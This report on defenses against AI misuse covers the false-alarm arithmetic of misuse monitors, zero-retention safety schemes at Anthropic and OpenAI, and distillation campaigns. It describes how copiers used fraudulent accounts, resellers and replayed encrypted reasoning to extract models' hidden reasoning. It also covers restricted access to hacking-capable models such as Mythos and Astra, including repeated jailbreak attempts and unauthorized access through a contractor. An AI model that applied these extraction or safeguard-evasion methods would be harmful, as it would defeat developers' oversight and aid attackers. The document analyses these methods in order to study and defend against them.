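Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare enough. Suppose customers run 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the monitor catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will catch about 10 attacks a day (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and raise about 1,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alert in a hundred will be real.

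If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the reviewers need about 250 hours a day, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. If use and attacks both grow tenfold, the monitor catches about 99 attacks a day and raises 10,000 false alarms, and reviewing the alerts takes more than 300 people. If use grows tenfold but attacks stay at 10 a day, the work still takes more than 300 people, but only about one alert in a thousand is real.

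To keep the original workload after tenfold growth, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. The easy way to do this is to flag only the most suspicious sessions, but then the monitor misses more attacks. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the workload, because nearly all the work comes from false alarms.

EFS divides this work among customers without reducing it. At the same rates, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alert every ten days. A large bank can manage that, but a smaller company may not have anyone to review the alerts, and after a hundred false alarms even a good reviewer may dismiss the real one. Real attacks wouldn't be spread so evenly. Most companies might go for months without a real alert, while a company with a stolen key could suddenly have dozens.

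The real burden could be lighter than in this example. A Safety Case can cover several conversations, so one review may settle many flagged sessions. An attacker who needs fifty sessions also gives the monitor fifty chances to detect misuse. But the example shows that a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, so buyers should ask Anthropic for both.

### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

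OpenAI instead let eligible API customers keep zero retention on its most advanced models, which spared them the disruption of a 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) confirmed this policy and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related interactions. Until then, OpenAI's safety systems had checked each of these customers' interactions separately, so the company had been selling its strongest models with the same gap in misuse detection that Anthropic's rule aimed to close.

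The two new systems are quite similar, and the main difference is in what happens after an alert.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys (in development) |
| What the developer gets after a flag | Access to the conversation for approved reviewers | An alert and metadata | The type and severity of the activity |
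| Who acts on it | Anthropic | The customer, who reports back | OpenAI decides on enforcement and the customer can appeal |

OpenAI says it may act against an account based on its limited signal. This deals better with customers who are hostile or stay silent, but an innocent customer could face enforcement over a conversation that nobody at OpenAI has read. The customer can then choose to share the text to clear itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check in August whether the system worked as described, because OpenAI planned to publish the technical details only in September. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide a customer's text from OpenAI even while the model processes it.

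In EFS, Google hosts Claude. When a company uses Claude through Google Cloud, Google operates the safeguards and the conversations stay within its environment. Amazon does the same on Bedrock. Google sells its own Gemini models separately, so a company that uses both Claude and Gemini can't assume that EFS protects its Gemini conversations or that anyone monitors them in the same way.

"Zero data retention" can also have exceptions. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for people to review even when a customer has zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the developer keeps metadata and safety signals, who controls the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could access the computers involved.

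## Copying a model by questioning it through its own API

A rival can distill a model using only harmless questions. It might ask Claude for thousands of pieces of working code and train its own model on them. A filter for dangerous requests won't stop this. American developers complained loudly about this practice in 2026 and mostly blamed Chinese competitors.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

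### How a student model learns from a teacher

The copier sends questions to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce the same answers. Both models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller:

L = − Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

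Here t runs over the positions in the answer and v over the tokens in the vocabulary. The student gives token v the probability pₜ(v), based on the question and the answer so far, and qₜ(v) is the target probability. If the copier has the teacher's full output probabilities, those are the targets. If it has only the text, the target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token.

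Suppose the teacher is completing "The invoice is" and gives "overdue" 60%, "late" 30% and "unpaid" 10%. With the full probabilities, the student learns how reasonable each of the three words is. It can still learn from text alone, but it needs more examples because it receives only "overdue".

An API normally returns either text alone or text with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A full list of probabilities could contain 100,000 numbers or more for every token of the answer. Few customers need the full list, and it would give someone copying the model much better training material. A copier can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but has to pay for each answer.

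### What carries over to the copy

Distillation gives the copier only an approximation of the original model. It works best for skills that are visible in the original's answers and that the copier can ask about repeatedly, such as writing code or using tools. A model trained on those answers learns much less about subjects the copier never asks about, and a small model may be unable to match a large one even with good examples.

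Copying a narrow skill can be cheap. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares defenses against distillation, considers an attacker who needs only a few thousand requests, costing tens of dollars.

Developers tend to hide their models' reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, and show customers a summary, because training on a worked solution usually teaches another model more than training on a final answer. OpenAI tested how much seeing the hidden reasoning helps, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). It trained two copies of one model on another model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a customer sees. The copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead when it could use the most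 computing that OpenAI tested, but with less computing the other copy did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack skills, but the result suggests that the visible answers already reveal a lot.

A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and the copier trains the student to earn higher scores. This form of reinforcement learning can teach the student more than imitation alone.

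The student doesn't acquire the safeguards that run on the developer's computers. It may learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data contains refusals, but the copier can leave those out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that a student trained only on harmless coding and defensive security work may still learn skills useful for attacks. The copier can train its own safeguards into the student, so a distilled model isn't necessarily unprotected.

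### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
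| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | over 3.4 million | Agents that reason and use tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced worked solutions for training. It also had Claude rewrite answers about dissidents and party leaders to pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects.

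Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

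The average account had fairly little traffic, about 670 exchanges (16 million divided by 24,000 accounts). Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be seven or eight exchanges a day, about what an office worker might send. Traffic varied a lot between accounts, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, closer to what a busy programmer might send but still not an obvious sign of copying.

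Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at a single skill. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other firms that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the links. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, but its post contains no logs or account data that an outsider could check.

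Other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. These reports make Anthropic's account more plausible, although all three companies compete with the developers they accuse.

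### The attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In July 2026 OpenAI detected an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models hide from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described the attempt on 30 September. The activity began at a low volume at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, about four each. OpenAI then searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

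The attackers took advantage of a design that lets OpenAI avoid storing customers' conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning and gives it to the customer's software, which sends it back with each new request. The attackers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and, without breaking the encryption, tried to get a model to write it out in plain text. Independent researchers had found similar weaknesses in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supports OpenAI's account of the method.

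The attribution has much less evidence behind it. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure whether a single group had directed everything. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for this link and declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI also didn't say how often the extraction had worked or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

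Anthropic made a similar accusation in September. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning by replaying it in new sessions.

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts, tightened sign-up and closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. Its later GPT-6.2 models tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in an average of 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but in only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate dropped from 22.9% to 0.9%. However,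 OpenAI designed the tests, and real attackers may find methods that the tests didn't include.

The attempts have continued. In November, OpenAI said it was acting each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in unauthorized distillation.

### What the two governments said

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said this let them release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defenses. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander".

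In July the American government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral,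 widely used technique.

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version, but the dates still wouldn't fit. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so using it needn't involve secret access. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

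### What the defenses cost honest customers

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because copiers used these routes most often. But students and new companies often have little paperwork to prove who they are, so stricter checks will probably delay or exclude some of them. A reseller may still be able to get past the checks by buying a real person's account.

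Limits on request volume burden honest heavy users more than copiers. If a developer halves the number of requests each account may send, a copier can use twice as many accounts. An honest programmer, whose coding agent may send hundreds of requests in an afternoon, can't easily do the same. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists narrower warning signs from the advisory, such as continuous use around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum. These signs are more useful than volume alone, but a legitimate company that runs agents overnight could show them too.

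Hiding reasoning makes a model harder to check. A bank that wants to know why Claude misread a loan application may get only a summary of its reasoning, and the summary may omit the mistake. OpenAI's new protection also discards later reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. This stops some attacks, but honest customers edit messages too, and the model may then have to redo its reasoning.

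Regional bans exclude honest Chinese programmers along with the copiers. Some of these programmers use the same resellers as the copiers, and their requests help hide the copying. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off these programmers too, but may barely affect a large copier. The agencies say Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route stops working. Action against resellers therefore needs cooperation from the cloud companies and other firms that sell access to the models.

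The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers slightly altered answers. Help Net Security adds that developers can move these customers to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for the best model, get worse answers and not know to appeal. Actual copiers may be more likely to notice, since the agencies say that they test the quality of answers to detect such measures.

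Altering answers may not stop a capable copier either. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, studied antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher model's word choices so that its answers remain useful to readers but train a student model badly. Whether the defense counted as effective depended on how many questions the attacker could ask, what other data it had and how it could use the API. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers usually test these defenses on students that learn only by distillation. A real copier would probably then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers it can check, and defenses that seemed to work often fail after this extra training.

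### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. Developers' terms forbid distillation, and anyone who opens an account accepts them. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the copiers also lied about who and where they were. Someone who thinks it is fair to train on a model's answers could still object to the use of 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

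Google calls distillation intellectual property theft, but that claim is harder to establish. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so it gives developers little protection for text that a model wrote. Answers sold to any paying customer also have a weak claim to trade secret protection. Hidden reasoning has a stronger claim because the developer deliberately withholds it.

Copying a model this way can also reasonably be seen as normal competition. Companies have long bought and studied their rivals' products, and customers benefit from cheap models. If a large developer can forbid its customers to learn from answers they have paid for, it can use its contracts to keep competitors out.

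American developers also built their models from other people's work. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and it settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). This makes it awkward for Anthropic to complain that others took its work without permission. But the security concern remains, because a copied model could help someone attack a hospital regardless of how Anthropic obtained its books.

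The security risk depends on how much dangerous ability the copier acquires and what safeguards it adds. Anthropic warns that foreign governments could use distilled models for military purposes or surveillance, and that the risk grows if the copier publishes the weights. This is plausible, but a strong model that a rival trains without copying poses the same risks. The added danger from distillation is that a rival may have such a model sooner.

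### How much of rivals' progress it explains

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. This claim supports its case for restricting exports of AI chips to China, because it suggests that Chinese firms haven't simply found ways to manage without the chips. Chinese developers have the opposite interest, since they want credit for their own work.

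The amount of copied text is small compared with the amount used to train a model. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the basic training that gives a model its language and general knowledge.

But the volume of copied data is a poor measure of its value. After a model's basic training, developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to teach it to reason, write code and use tools, which were the skills the copiers wanted. Millions of good examples could save a developer a lot of time and money at that stage. The agencies are therefore right that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million would understate the true cost if it leaves out copied data.

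DeepSeek and Moonshot show how much the role of distillation can vary. Anthropic found only about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy, unless the company got much more from other models or escaped detection. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out about six weeks before the American government accused Moonshot of copying, so its answers probably shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

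The best way to measure the effect would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. Anthropic's February post includes no such test. Its evidence supports the claim that rivals wanted Claude's answers and obtained many of them, but doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without them.

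## Limiting the strongest cyber models to chosen users

A developer can also keep a dangerous ability from attackers by giving it only to customers it has checked, which developers call trusted access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, and offered it to about 50 organizations so that they could fix their own software. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which helps only if their fixes reach people's computers before attackers get equally strong models.

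### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Mozilla's experience supports this account. It used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

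Anthropic voluntarily withheld the whole model because it had no safeguards precise enough to let defenders find such flaws while stopping attackers.

Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, didn't require the restriction. Anthropic could therefore have lifted the restriction at any time.

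Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Five months later, OpenAI restricted Astra for much the same reason that Anthropic had restricted its model. Still, announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention, so tests by outsiders are especially useful here.

### What the British tests measured

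The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can break into safely. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to complete control of it, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

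In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The earlier version finished in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, no model had passed that range before.

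The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, somebody might notice the intruder partway through the attack and disconnect it. The Institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

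The tests may understate the danger because the Institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. At Anthropic's prices for partners, 100 million tokens cost at most $12,500, so a well-funded attacker could afford to spend much more.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a different objection from skeptics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since attackers were using weaker Claude models to break into organizations during the same months. But by mid-May the Institute was already comparing the two companies' models. One developer can't restrict access to these capabilities on its own if a rival can offer something similar within weeks.

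### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic called its program for selected defenders Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also let in more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

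On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many supplied power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had looked for organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if compromised. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

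This is a sensible way to choose, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. Two hundred members is also very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need such tools.

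In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, to the public. It could do this because it made Fable's filters broad enough to block most work that could help either an attacker or a defender, so it did not have to tell the two apart. As a result, honest security engineers needed another way to get the full model.

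### The people who got in through a supplier

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had bypassed the restriction on the day Mythos Preview was announced and had used the model regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location, helped by information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

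Bloomberg's report of unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model is very probably right. Bloomberg had an unnamed source but also saw documents, and Anthropic didn't deny the story. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had found no evidence of an impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

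The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. More worryingly, the group had been using the model for two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that journalists may have learned of the access before the company's own monitoring detected it, though the company didn't say so.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Adding partners increases the risk. If 50 organizations each gave access to 25 people, and each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among those 1,250 people would be about 12%. With 200 such organizations and 5,000 people, it would be about 39%.

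However, the April leak came from a supplier that Anthropic already used, not from a Glasswing partner, so it could have happened even if Anthropic had kept the number of partners small. Adding partners increases risk, but a developer also has to watch its own contractors.

Lindner argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because the forum happened to have a member with a contractor's access. But a foreign intelligence service would have much stronger reasons to look for such a person.

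### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic next gave defenders the model's results without letting them give it instructions. From August 2026, companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who receives only a fix cannot ask the model to write an attack. This lowers the risk considerably. But a customer could also scan widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can copy, and the resulting list of flaws would help an attacker, so Anthropic still has to consider who its customers are.

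In October, Anthropic gave far more people direct access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels, and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
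| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing attack code | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company provides its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of real work, such as a recognized accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the American government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

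These checks would have stopped the GTG-1002 attackers' trick of telling Claude that they worked for a security firm, but a state could still pass them by setting up a real company, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year. Some checks also depend on the applicant's honesty. For example, an organization has to attest that it runs background checks on its staff.

Anthropic generally requires members of the program to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. But it makes an exception for customers who already have zero data retention on its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic has to rely more on the identity check for these customers, because it has less data to monitor afterwards.

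### OpenAI's levels for Astra

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to then extend these features to users of Daybreak Blue, the company's program for defensive security work. Everyone else gets a version that should refuse advanced cyberattack requests, and OpenAI accepts that this version may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

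The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can close the account of an attacker who keeps trying, but the example shows why a good refusal rate isn't enough without monitoring.

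With Astra, all customers use the same model, and safeguards determine what each can do with it. Anthropic has moved toward the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 still share one underlying model. In Anthropic's own tests, the generally available Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off solved 67.6% of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. In April, ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview. Now the cyber ability is in products that anyone can buy, so a successful jailbreak could do much more damage.

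### Who gains and who is left out

The argument for restriction is that defenders need time, and some people with no stake in Anthropic accepted it. The title of Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, suggests that the software developer Simon Willison was one of them.

Anthropic gave up some revenue to provide that time. It didn't sell a model of this strength to the general public for nine weeks, from 7 April until the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. The $100 million in credits is less than 1% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, but the lost sales could have been worth much more. Anthropic also benefited from the restriction, gaining publicity and closer ties with some of the world's biggest companies.

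Critics can fairly object that the program favored companies that were already powerful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing, were among the first members. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, also had access to the model, while many of their smaller competitors did not. Anthropic may have chosen members honestly and still produced this result, because companies whose failure would affect 100 million people are usually large.

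Small organizations benefit when large ones repair shared software. If Mozilla fixes Firefox, a village clinic that uses it becomes safer after its next update. But nobody in Glasswing will scan the clinic's own appointment system. Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies most, because they can't keep up as the attacks grow more complex. Defense Access and the $35 million in credits Anthropic offered in August for securing open-source software help smaller organizations, though they came months after the large companies got started.

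Restricting access also lets a private company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic chooses who qualifies, and it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A foreign electric utility that wants Specialized Access needs approval from an American company that consults the American government, which in June ordered the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

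However, somebody has to decide who gets access. If Anthropic had sold the full model to anyone who could pay, the clinic could have bought it, but so could a ransomware gang that knew much better how to use it.

### Whether defenders patch fast enough

A software flaw can still do damage after defenders find it. To prevent that, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, so these remaining steps became the bottleneck.

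According to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview identified 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. Experts, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. If the 62.4% rate held for the rest, the projects had nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

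Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about 14%. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Even at 75 fixes a week, they would need a year to fix 3,900 flaws.

These figures are early. Software makers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes was probably higher. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would leave out the slowest cases.

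Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer in another organization to agree to a change. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The contrast suggests that more money and staff for open-source maintainers would help at least as much as a better model for finding flaws.

A published fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then look for computers that haven't been updated. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November did this. A rush of fixes from Glasswing could therefore make slow updaters less safe for a while. Three security organizations warned in a joint report, cited in CyberScoop's coverage of the June expansion, that attackers with AI were likely to overwhelm many organizations in the near term.

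### How long the head start lasts

The chosen users' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model that nobody controls. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main concern.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best private ones in general ability. The AI Security Institute estimates that they are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The Institute's range is the better guide for a security team, because an open model can catch up on Epoch's measure by improving at mathematics or writing while remaining worse at breaking into networks. Neither estimate is a forecast of when criminals will carry out their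 first serious attack with such a model.

Early August 2026 was four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and early November was seven months after it. How much time defenders had depended heavily on when they got access to the model.

| Defenders | Earliest access | Head start if the lag is four months | Head start if the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 4 months | 7 months |
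| Members added in June | 2 June | About 2 months | About 5 months |
| Security teams in the October program | 6 October | None | About 1 month |

The table is only a rough guide because both lags are estimates based on other models. They don't prove that anyone could download an equal of Mythos Preview by November. The October users also got newer models, which open-weight developers will need more time to match. But a water company that joined in June may have had only two months to scan its systems, write fixes and install them, even if it met Anthropic's security requirements on the first day.

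A new restricted model can give defenders another head start on flaws that older models couldn't find, but it doesn't help with the backlog of flaws that older models have found. Once an open-weight model comparable to those older models is available, attackers can look for the flaws in that backlog on their own machines, and no developer can revoke their access.

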